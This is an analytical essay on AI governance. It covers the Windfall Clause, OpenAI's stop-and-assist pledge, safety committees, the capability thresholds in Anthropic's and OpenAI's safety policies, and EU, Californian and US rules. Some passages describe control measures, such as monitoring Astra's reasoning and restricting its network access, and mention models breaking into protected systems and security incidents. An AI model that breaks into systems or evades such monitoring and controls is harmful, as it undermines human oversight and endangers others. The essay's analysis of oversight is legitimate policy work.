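*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post by a law student, raises a more technical difficulty in English law. Courts there usually award money for a broken contract, but only for losses that seemed reasonably likely when the parties signed. A judge may dismiss a future windfall as "remote speculation". Suppose a company owes $488 billion but expects only a 30% chance of losing in court, and an award of half the sum if it loses. It would then expect breaking the promise to cost about $73 billion on average, plus legal fees. The objection is weaker once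 the company has earned the profits, because the court can then calculate the sum due from its accounts. It is stronger if the company breaks the contract earlier, for example by selling its technology before making much money.

The post recommends that experts settle the value of a lost windfall and that the company promise shares instead of cash. English judges are more willing to order a company to hand over shares that the recipient cannot buy elsewhere. The recipient should also give something in return, since courts will not order a company to carry out a promise that is purely a gift. None of these fixes is certain to work, and the company would probably insist on sceptical experts.

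A company might try to avoid paying under the clause in the same ways that companies often reduce their taxes, by moving profits to subsidiaries or moving its headquarters abroad. The clause can prevent most of this by binding the parent company and counting the worldwide profits of every subsidiary. The contract still applies if the company changes country, though the recipient needs a court whose orders the company cannot ignore. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the company also could not avoid the clause by quickly paying out its profits as dividends, because it has to take its debts into account before it pays shareholders.

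It is harder to stop a signatory from selling the technology to a company that has not signed. The report replies that the sale price would count as profit, so a seller that gets full value has nothing to gain. That is true if the buyer already knows what the technology can earn. But in the $268 trillion economy, a lab that sells early for $200 billion would be below the first threshold and owe nothing, and the buyer could then earn $5 trillion a year and owe nothing either. A contract could forbid any sale to a company that refuses to take on the clause. However, English courts will not normally undo a sale to an honest buyer who did not know of the ban, so the ban would have to be so widely known that no buyer could claim ignorance.

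The remaining objections are that investors might prefer a company that has not signed, and that this would put the more public-spirited labs at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the recipient in shares that rank behind those of new investors, so that new investment is unaffected. They also argue that a company without the clause may face heavier taxes or expropriation if it becomes that rich, and that signing earns goodwill from the start.

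*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tested the idea in a mathematical model of companies racing to build powerful AI. In a wide range of scenarios, the companies gained from joining. They joined more often when the race was more dangerous, and rarely wanted to leave after learning how capable their rivals were. This is encouraging, but the companies in the model have to believe that the commitments are credible, which Leike disputes.

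*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, by Larks, argues that if a company's managers decide where the donated money goes, they gain enormous influence by winning the race, and so have another reason to hurry. Giving that decision to an independent trust would address much of this concern, and O'Keefe and colleagues outline several such trusts. A commenter on Larks's piece knew of no company that had set up a legally binding windfall clause.

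Governments could tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better, and would let a company pay less under the clause if its taxes were already very high. They argue for the clause because it requires the agreement of a few companies instead of a political majority, and because it can send money to countries whose governments have no power to tax the winning company. The clause would not replace OpenAI's old commitment on control, because a company could pay in full and still decide alone how to use AGI.

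### Pledges with published terms

Some founders and foundations have promised money without waiting for a windfall. The table covers pledges with at least some published terms.

| Pledge | Published terms | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion | Health research and protecting society against AI risks, with no timetable | No binding terms published |
| OpenAI Foundation's plan for 2026 to 2027 | At least $1 billion in a year | No, it is a spending plan |
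| The Giving Pledge | Billionaires give away more than half their wealth | No |
| Founders Pledge | Technology entrepreneurs give a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares | Yes, according to O'Keefe and colleagues |

Taylor called the $25 billion an initial commitment, but the announcement gives no deadline for fulfilling it. A foundation that spent $1 billion a year would take 25 years.

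None of these pledges depends on AGI. The Founders Pledge comes closest to a workable model for a pledge that does, because it is binding and takes effect when the founder sells shares, which happens on a clear date and at a clear price. But the founder chooses when to sell, so a founder who keeps all their shares in a company that builds AGI could become one of the richest people in the world and owe nothing under the pledge.

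## Promising to stop, slow down or help a rival

A company that gives away all its profits can still build AGI faster than is safe. OpenAI tried to address this danger in its 2018 Charter by promising to stop competing with a rival that was close to building AGI, and to help it instead. Under the heading "Long-term safety", OpenAI explained that it feared a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

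### What OpenAI promised in 2018

The stop-and-assist commitment applies if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI planned to settle the details in case-by-case agreements and gave only an example of a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The Charter does not name anyone to estimate that chance, so the job presumably falls to OpenAI's own board or managers. A small difference of opinion could decide whether OpenAI has to stop competing. A forecaster who gives the rival a 30% chance of succeeding in each year would put the two-year chance at 51%, which is enough, while one who gives it 28% a year would arrive at 48%, which is not.

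"Success" is also ambiguous. Suppose forecasters are 90% sure that one of three labs will build AGI within two years, and give OpenAI a 25% chance of being first and its rivals 35% and 30%. If success means being first, neither rival has a better-than-even chance, so OpenAI does not have to stop even though AGI is almost certain to arrive. If success means building AGI at all, both rivals might meet the condition, and OpenAI would have to choose which one to help. The example trigger works best when one rival is far ahead, but OpenAI was worried about a close race.

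The Charter does not define "value-aligned" either, and a rival's stated mission is a poor guide to whether it qualifies. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes the missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all promise to benefit humanity, and argues that the companies still put their financial interests first whenever the two conflict. OpenAI would therefore have to judge a rival by its behaviour. The most likely candidate is Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, but OpenAI would hardly be a neutral judge of its values. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the deep split between the two companies for a race towards ever more powerful models.

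Assistance could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff, computing power and the weights of OpenAI's best models. OpenAI would also have to decide how much of its work to stop. It might only stop training new models, or it might also withdraw ChatGPT and lose the income that pays for its cloud contracts, though its suppliers would still expect payment.

The Charter does not require OpenAI to prepare, whether by tracking its rivals' progress or by keeping a draft agreement ready. If OpenAI starts negotiating only once a rival qualifies, the talks will use up part of the two years. A rival that went to court would have the same problem as the tenant in *Joseph Martin*, whose lease left the rent to be agreed later, because almost all the important terms of the assistance are still to be agreed.

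### Whether the promise still binds OpenAI

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware both included the Charter in the restructuring agreements, but Delaware's wording is stronger. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI Group PBC must use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the business to "publish" the Charter, and adds that the Charter describes the principles the business will use. OpenAI could argue that keeping the Charter online is enough to comply with the California text.

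80,000 Hours described the commitment as still binding after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain also considered it an important concession, and quoted a lawyer from the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But it pointed out that the commitment would legally bind the business only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. Both descriptions are partly right. The attorneys general can sue OpenAI if it breaks its agreements with them, and OpenAI cannot end the California agreement without the attorney general's written consent, but it has no enforceable obligation to a rival lab.

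The directors of the business would at least have a legal justification for keeping the promise. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to weigh their shareholders' interests, and few shareholders want their company to help a competitor. But the agreements forbid OpenAI's directors to consider those interests on safety and security issues. The Charter treats stop-and-assist as a safety matter, so the rule probably covers it, although OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security".

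OpenAI may be able to change the Charter fairly easily. It has to give California 21 days' notice before changing the business's mission, but the list of changes that need notice does not include the Charter. The California agreement also identifies the Charter by its web address instead of reproducing the text, which could lead to a dispute if OpenAI edited the page.

OpenAI has so far left the Charter unchanged and published a separate statement of principles. Altman (2026) set these out in *Our principles* on 26 April, the day before OpenAI announced its revised terms with Microsoft. He acknowledges that OpenAI has become far more influential and promises that the company will be open about any later changes to the principles. Euronews (2026) noted that they do not mention stepping aside for a safer project. In June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by these five principles.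 The Charter was still online in September, including the promise to step aside, according to Not For Private Gain, which found little public indication of how OpenAI now regards it.

Leaving the promise out of a newer document suggests that OpenAI's managers are not planning around it, but does not cancel the company's duties under the agreements.

OpenAI's business must report publicly on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, which puts the first report at around the end of October 2026. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain did its review in September. The campaigners asked OpenAI to confirm in the report that it still stands by stop-and-assist, and to describe what it has done to prepare. It is not clear that OpenAI has done either. The agreement does not list subjects that the report must cover, so OpenAI could probably comply without mentioning the promise.

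### Whether a rival has met the condition

The argument that OpenAI should already be negotiating with Anthropic relies partly on OpenAI's own forecasts. Not For Private Gain reports that in an August 2026 interview, Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of the year that he would call AGI. Anthropic's public models are about as capable as OpenAI's, so if OpenAI expects to succeed within months, it can hardly give Anthropic less than an even chance of succeeding within two years. Anthropic has also written the long-term benefit of humanity into its certificate of incorporation and publishes a safety policy.

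OpenAI's best reply is that the rival has to come close "before we do", and a lab that is level with OpenAI has not done that. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show no clear leader, since Anthropic's model does better on one setup and OpenAI's on the other. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, no rival can get there first and the promise can never apply. OpenAI's confidence in its own progress therefore weakens the restraint, even though a race is no less dangerous when OpenAI leads.

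Another reply is that the race would continue even if OpenAI stopped. Google and several other companies would still be competing, so Anthropic would gain help but not necessarily time. OpenAI could also dispute that any rival is safety-conscious enough, since the security incidents of 2026 involved models from several labs, including Anthropic, though OpenAI's own record would make that argument awkward.

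On the public evidence, at least one rival has probably passed the two-year test, but none has clearly come close to AGI ahead of OpenAI, so OpenAI is not plainly breaking its promise. But whether it is breaking the promise may depend on the labs' unreleased models, which outsiders cannot rank. The promise would be worth more if OpenAI had to compare itself with its rivals at fixed intervals and publish the result.

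### What competition law would allow

Competitors who agree to stop competing usually break the law, and a concern for safety may not excuse them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. OpenAI's promise is based on a similar claim, that competition can make AI development dangerous.

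How OpenAI carried out the promise would matter a great deal.

| What OpenAI does | Likely position under American competition law |
|---|---|
| Stops training a model by its own decision | Generally lawful, because the ban on restraints of trade covers agreements |
| Publishes its safety research, or gives it to a rival | Generally lawful |
| Starts a joint research project with the rival | Possible, since courts weigh its benefits against the harm to competition |
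| Merges with the rival or sells itself to it | Needs review by competition authorities |
| Agrees with the rival to leave the market | Highest risk |

The last row is closest to the Charter's wording. OpenAI would be safer if it announced its own decision to stop and then set up a separate research project with the rival. It could also ask the US Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge a particular plan. A favourable answer would not prevent private lawsuits or bind other countries' authorities, so a company that wanted certainty would need an exemption from Congress.

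OpenAI now prefers a collective approach. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that labs need shared standards for when to slow or stop development, and that OpenAI would build them voluntarily with other labs, with or without government support. A common safety standard is easier to defend in court than one company's withdrawal from the market, but labs that agreed to pause at the same time might still face a legal challenge. Lehane does not mention stop-and-assist. In 2018 OpenAI had offered to give up its place among the labs, but under a shared standard it would keep that place because every lab would slow down.

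### The committee that can halt a release

The restructuring agreements include a more practical safeguard. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the business to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release. It can do this even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits, so it does not have to decide whether the model is AGI or has crossed any threshold.

The committee has used this power, at least mildly. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial in May 2026 that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked many other times for more data before its final review, which caused delays too, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain's account of the testimony does not identify the models, the reasons or the length of the delays. The committee is older than the restructuring, so some of these events may have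 happened before October 2025.

The committee has shown that it can delay a release when the business is willing to wait, but it has not shown publicly that it can stop a model worth billions of dollars over the managers' objections. The lawyer Tyler Whitmer worried in late 2025 that the committee's four part-time members might lack the nerve to do that. All of them except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. Not For Private Gain points out that the Foundation has another reason to favour speed, because its warrant for extra shares pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold.

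The Foundation now has two directors, out of 11, who do not sit on the business's board. According to the OpenAI Report Card, a review by campaigners, the second is Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the business. OpenAI cannot easily blame the agreements for this, because they require the business to provide staff, research and access to its models free of charge when the Foundation reasonably needs them to support its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The board could therefore demand full-time staff for the committee now, though most of its members are also directors of the business.

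The agreements are also clearer about releases than about work inside the company. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", but the strongest measure the agreements name is halting a release. A dangerous model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state sued both the Foundation and the business under unfair competition and public nuisance laws over a security incident involving experimental models. California is evidently willing to sue OpenAI over safety, but suing after an incident is a poor substitute for having a committee that can stop a test.

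### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Safety policies set several capability thresholds rather than depending on whether AGI has arrived. One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers the possibility that AI speeds up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep pace.

Anthropic quantified this threshold in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It would be met if a single year brought as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic measured progress by "effective" training compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing power. It estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years' worth would be roughly 1,000-fold. Either observed or projected growth of that size could meet the threshold.

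METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. With access to internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

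Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

METR's doubling and the 2024 threshold both describe two years' progress in one, but they measure it differently. METR compared Anthropic with a more recent period and looked at performance on tasks, whereas the 2024 wording used effective compute. Anthropic could therefore accept METR's estimate and still say that it had not observed the acceleration its policy describes. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

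Anthropic's financial interests may have made the declaration easier. A company that is about to sell shares has little reason to hide that its research is speeding up. It also has good reason to be accurate, since investors can sue over false statements in a listing document.

The consequences of crossing this threshold have become milder. Under the 2024 policy, a model that crossed it needed much stronger protection against theft, and Anthropic expected to have to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. If the company could not meet the required standard, it had to hold back. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to stop training unilaterally when its safeguards fell short, because a pause by one company might achieve little while others carried on. It now relies more on published risk reports and outside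 review, so crossing the threshold obliges Anthropic to explain and defend its safeguards but does not automatically stop its research.

With that February change, Anthropic faced the problem OpenAI had tried to solve in 2018, which is that a lab may lose its influence if it stops alone. OpenAI had promised to help whichever careful lab was in front, but Anthropic chose to keep going and publish more about the risks.

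### OpenAI's critical level for cybersecurity

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI research. Its highest level is "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

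Under the framework, as Not For Private Gain describes it, OpenAI should stop developing a model that reaches the critical level. The framework, last revised in April 2025, did not specify safeguards for such a model because OpenAI planned to add them before it built one, but OpenAI did not add them in time.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might reach the critical level |
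| 18 August | Promised new safeguards and an updated framework, and said many training and testing jobs remained paused |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest training run |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra had reached the critical level |
| Later in September | Launched GPT-6 Astra |

Because of the threshold, OpenAI paused work until it could move the work to more secure systems, and it restricted the model's access to networks and tools. Lehane adds that OpenAI began monitoring everything Astra did, including its written reasoning, and required staff to test Astra's alignment before wider use inside the company.

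OpenAI chose these safeguards, which may have been good ones, while it was already building the model they were meant to contain. Not For Private Gain calls them improvised. A company that writes its safeguards in advance has to meet a standard it set before it knew how much compliance would delay its work. OpenAI knew by August how much delay each extra precaution would cause, and there was no earlier text to check its choices against. The restarted training run is also hard to reconcile with a rule to stop development, unless OpenAI thought the new safeguards satisfied the rule.

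The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that later that month OpenAI delayed the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, during a wider push in the industry to slow down until safety measures caught up.

OpenAI also has a weaker policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with California and European rules. California can fine the company for breaking it. Not For Private Gain found that this framework leaves out the rule on stopping development at the critical level and applies mainly to models released outside the company. OpenAI therefore faces less legal risk if it breaks or rewrites the stricter promise.

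### Whether narrower triggers have worked better

Within ten weeks of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI each declared that they had reached a threshold. Nobody has invoked the stop-and-assist pledge in the more than eight years it has existed.

| | Stop-and-assist | Anthropic's research threshold | OpenAI's critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A careful rival comes close to AGI first | AI greatly speeds up AI progress | A model can break into many well-protected systems by itself |
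| Who decides | Not stated | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the company must do | Stop competing and help the rival | Justify and strengthen its safeguards | Stop development and add safeguards |
| Who can revise it | OpenAI, within the restructuring agreements | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Declared | Never | November 2026 | September 2026 |

A narrow event is easier to recognise because engineers can test whether a model breaks into protected systems without first having to agree on what share of human work it can do or compare it with a rival's secret models. Anthropic's threshold also allows a declaration based on expected progress, which suits a warning because waiting for proof would defeat its purpose.

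The consequences of declaring probably mattered just as much. Some of OpenAI's work stopped for a few weeks, and Anthropic had to explain more. Stop-and-assist could end OpenAI's whole business. Lévesque cites Anthropic's filing for the first nine months of 2026, which shows revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion. At that rate, a company that stopped selling its models would give up about $3.7 billion in revenue a month while still paying for most of its computing. A company might also avoid declaring that a narrow trigger had been met if the consequences were this severe, so these cases do not prove that precise wording alone determines whether a company declares.

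They show that a company will sometimes declare that it has reached a threshold even when that is inconvenient in the short term, which is some evidence against Lévesque's view that financial interest always wins. But each company chose the tests, judged the results and could change the consequences. Anthropic softened its policy about nine months before it met the threshold, and OpenAI reached its critical level before writing the rules for that level.

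A drafter could deal with much of this by specifying which version of the policy applies, requiring the company to publish its safeguards before it trains a model likely to need them, and giving an outsider the right to declare that the company has crossed the threshold. The last of these would help because an outsider may judge differently from the company. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August report, it judged the acceleration to be greater than Anthropic had reported. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which began in November 2026, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work at a secure site inside the company, with rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They evaluate the models' alignment and OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring, but OpenAI still decides whether a model has reached the critical level.

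## How governments write advanced AI into laws and plans

Anthropic softened its safety policy nine months before it met one of the policy's thresholds, and it needed nobody's consent. A legislature can remove that freedom by putting a threshold in a statute. The European Union and California have both done this without using the term AGI. The measures that name AGI or superintelligence are mostly plans and promises, and few depend on what an AI system can do.

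### The European Union's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. This standard rises as the best models improve and would be hard to apply by itself, so Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations meets it.

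The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example of a computing trigger would pass that level in about 28 hours. Under the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, the count includes later fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data as well as the main training run. A developer that spends 9 × 10²⁴ operations on the main run and 2 × 10²⁴ on artificial data therefore exceeds the threshold.

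The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer can argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk despite the computing used. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

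Developers in this class must test their models, including by simulating attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but crossing the threshold does not itself require anyone to stop.

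The drafters of a private contract could copy this design, in which an easy measurement starts the process and whoever wants an exception has to argue for it. The design is weaker for models that a lab keeps to itself, because the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market.

### How California makes a company keep its own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also starts with computing power. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take the cluster in the example about eleven and a half days. The heaviest duties apply to those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

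SB 53 requires each of these large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law describes as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The company sets its own capability thresholds. The framework must also cover the company's safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally.

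Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release any model that can design a dangerous virus until an outside team has tested it. If the company skips the test, the state's attorney general can sue, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Before SB 53, the company would mainly have faced criticism. But the court would judge only whether the company kept its promise, not whether the promise was good enough.

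The company can also change the promise without a regulator's approval, but it has to publish a materially revised framework within 30 days and give its reasons. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise less in the first place. The framework OpenAI published to comply with California's law leaves out its promise to stop development at the critical level, which fits that concern.

SB 53's penalty is small for a company the size of Anthropic, which had revenue of roughly $1 million every twelve minutes in the first nine months of 2026. Under the European rule, a company with annual turnover of $40 billion could be fined $1.2 billion. SB 53 probably works more through publicity than through fines, since it also forbids materially false statements about a company's compliance and protects employees who report serious dangers.

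### A federal review with an unpublished threshold

The federal government relies on voluntary review. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, set up a framework for officials to examine the most advanced models for national security risks. Participating developers give the government up to a month to review a model before its public release, Fortune (2026) reported. Earlier drafts had proposed 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

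The order applies to a "covered frontier model", and BGR notes that the government sets the standard for what counts as one. Few of the private arrangements gave that decision to anyone other than the developer. But the public could not judge the standard, and on 9 September a coalition of policy advocates asked President Trump to release the framework, in a letter published by ARI (2026). Officials may have good reason to keep some tests secret, since a published list of dangerous questions could help an attacker. They could still publish the level of ability that brings a model under review.

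### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Congress has named AGI in a statute. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. A Senate bill of July 2025 had called it the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (LegiPlex, *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604*, 2025). The later compromise bill left AGI out of the committee's name but kept it in the committee's tasks (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, 2025).

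The section's text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), gives the committee these main jobs:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from new kinds of model to chips designed to work like the brain
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and how the United States could defend itself
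- work out how commanders can keep control of such systems and override them

The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the country's second-highest military officer jointly lead the committee, which also includes the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The deadline for creating it was 1 April 2026. It must meet at least every three months. The Deputy Secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

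Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, count this provision among the most notable of the act's nearly two dozen on AI. It is useful preparation, but every step is tied to a date. If a lab announces AGI in mid-2027, the section gives the committee no new power and requires no special meeting. If AGI arrives in 2028, the committee may no longer exist. The section defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, so the members will have to choose a definition or plan without one. The missing definition matters less for a planning body than for a contract, because nobody loses a right if the members disagree about what AGI means.

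### The White House Accord and the new name for AI

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four commitments cover internal controls, independent audits and review by a board committee. The controls should let a company monitor what its models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems. The government announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

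The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic then agreed to do.

| What each company is to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
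| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Put basic internal standards for those controls into effect | January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is complying | January 2027 |

Anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. The auditor's work will be harder to judge, because the companies have set no date for finishing it and each company writes the standards the auditor will presumably apply. None of the commitments becomes stricter if a model becomes more dangerous.

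On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order adopts the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by people. According to the law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, existing laws, regulations and contracts stay as they are unless amended.

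A contract trigger has to separate the time before an event from the time after it. The federal definition of Super Intelligence can't do this because it covers email filters, which were making predictions decades before the order gave Super Intelligence that name. Under that definition, a licence that ended "when the developer builds Super Intelligence" would end on the day the parties signed it. In 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly discussed replacing AGI with artificial superintelligence in their contract, as a much harder test. A drafter who made the same change today using the federal definition would set a test that email filters already pass.

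The legal definition may also change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new one, which puts the deadline at 28 November. On 6 December, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still quoted the old definition. A contract that refers to federal law "as amended" would take on whatever definition Congress adopts, so the parties should copy the wording they want into the contract.

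Giella found both terms on federal websites, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, would reserve the new term for a model that is "close to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence". His definition could distinguish some models from others, but someone would have to decide where the bar is and how close a model must be to it.

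### Proposals on human control and when to slow down

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November 2026 for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

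The duty to keep control is continuous, so no event has to trigger it. But there must be a way to recognise a breach, and Burnham's proposal does not yet provide one. For example, an engineer who approves a thousand of a model's decisions an hour is formally in control but cannot have read them.

OpenAI and Microsoft have both asked for binding rules on the same danger. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. Lehane also called for governments to agree on ways to measure progress towards AI that builds its own successors, and on "shared safety bars" for slowing or stopping. Under this proposal, a lab should slow down if it cannot otherwise meet a bar. Lehane does not propose a level for any of these bars.

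Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also proposes "graduated boundaries" on AI research that runs without people, with limits that tighten as autonomy, capability and risk increase. A government could first demand information and tests, then restrict access to computing power, and finally take stronger public control. Legislators would authorise the later steps in advance. The paper defines the order of these steps better than OpenAI's proposal does, but its executive summary does not specify the level of autonomy at which any step would begin.

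A law might, for instance, apply when a model chooses, runs and evaluates experiments on its successor for seven days without a person approving any of them. An inspector could check this from the lab's records. But the lab could avoid the law by having someone click "approve" every sixth day, so the law would have to specify what that person must review.

The one precise condition in Lehane's article concerns warnings to victims. OpenAI wants companies to notify another organisation promptly if a model gets past that organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. Investigators can establish each of these facts because the harm has already happened. The conditions for a rule on slowing down are harder to define because the rule has to work before any harm occurs.

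| Measure | Event | Who decides | What follows | Testable condition about a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training passes 10²⁵ operations, or the Commission designates the model | The Commission, subject to the courts | Testing, safeguards and incident reports | Yes, the computing figure |
| SB 53 | Training passes 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million for the main duties | A court, if the attorney general sues | The company must publish and follow a framework | Yes, the computing figure |
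| June 2026 order | A model meets the federal standard | The federal government | Voluntary review before release | Not publicly, while the standard is secret |
| Pentagon committee | Fixed dates | Congress set them | Policy work and a report | No |
| White House Accord | Fixed dates | The companies | Teams, auditors and standards | No |
| British proposal | None yet | Nobody yet | Talks on shared principles | No |
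| OpenAI's proposal | A lab cannot meet a shared safety bar | Governments | Development slows or stops | Only for notifying victims |
| Microsoft's proposal | Autonomy, capability and risk increase | Governments | Tests, then limits | Not in the executive summary |

The two laws with a testable condition base it on the computing that goes into a model. The proposals that address what a model can do do not yet include a test for it. A computing figure is good enough to decide who must file reports, but a government that wants to halt a project will need stronger evidence, because a mistake would harm the developer far more.

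### Countries that borrow a definition

Most countries have no leading AI lab and may be tempted to copy a definition of AGI from a company that does. Aguilera Briones argues that this would give away power, because whoever defines AGI determines when someone can announce that it has arrived. That announcement can change company valuations, start or delay regulation and redirect public research money, and companies choose their definitions with their own plans in mind. Aguilera Briones therefore wants public institutions to have "definitional sovereignty", the ability to contest, certify and revise the definitions they import.

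Suppose a country has 10 million workers, of whom 6 million farm and 1 million work in call centres and back offices for foreign clients. Its parliament promises to support displaced workers once AGI arrives, and copies the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which requires systems to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". AI then takes over all the call-centre and office work. Measured by number of jobs, that is only 10% of the country's work, so the definition isn't met and the support never starts. The country needed a trigger based on its own risk, such as the loss of 300,000 jobs in a year, rather than a definition OpenAI wrote to describe its own goal.

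The usual objection to government-written tests for advanced AI is that governments lack the knowledge to write good ones. Companies see their models months before anyone else and know which scores a developer can inflate. Microsoft makes a version of this argument, advising governments to build on emerging industry standards and practices instead of starting from scratch.

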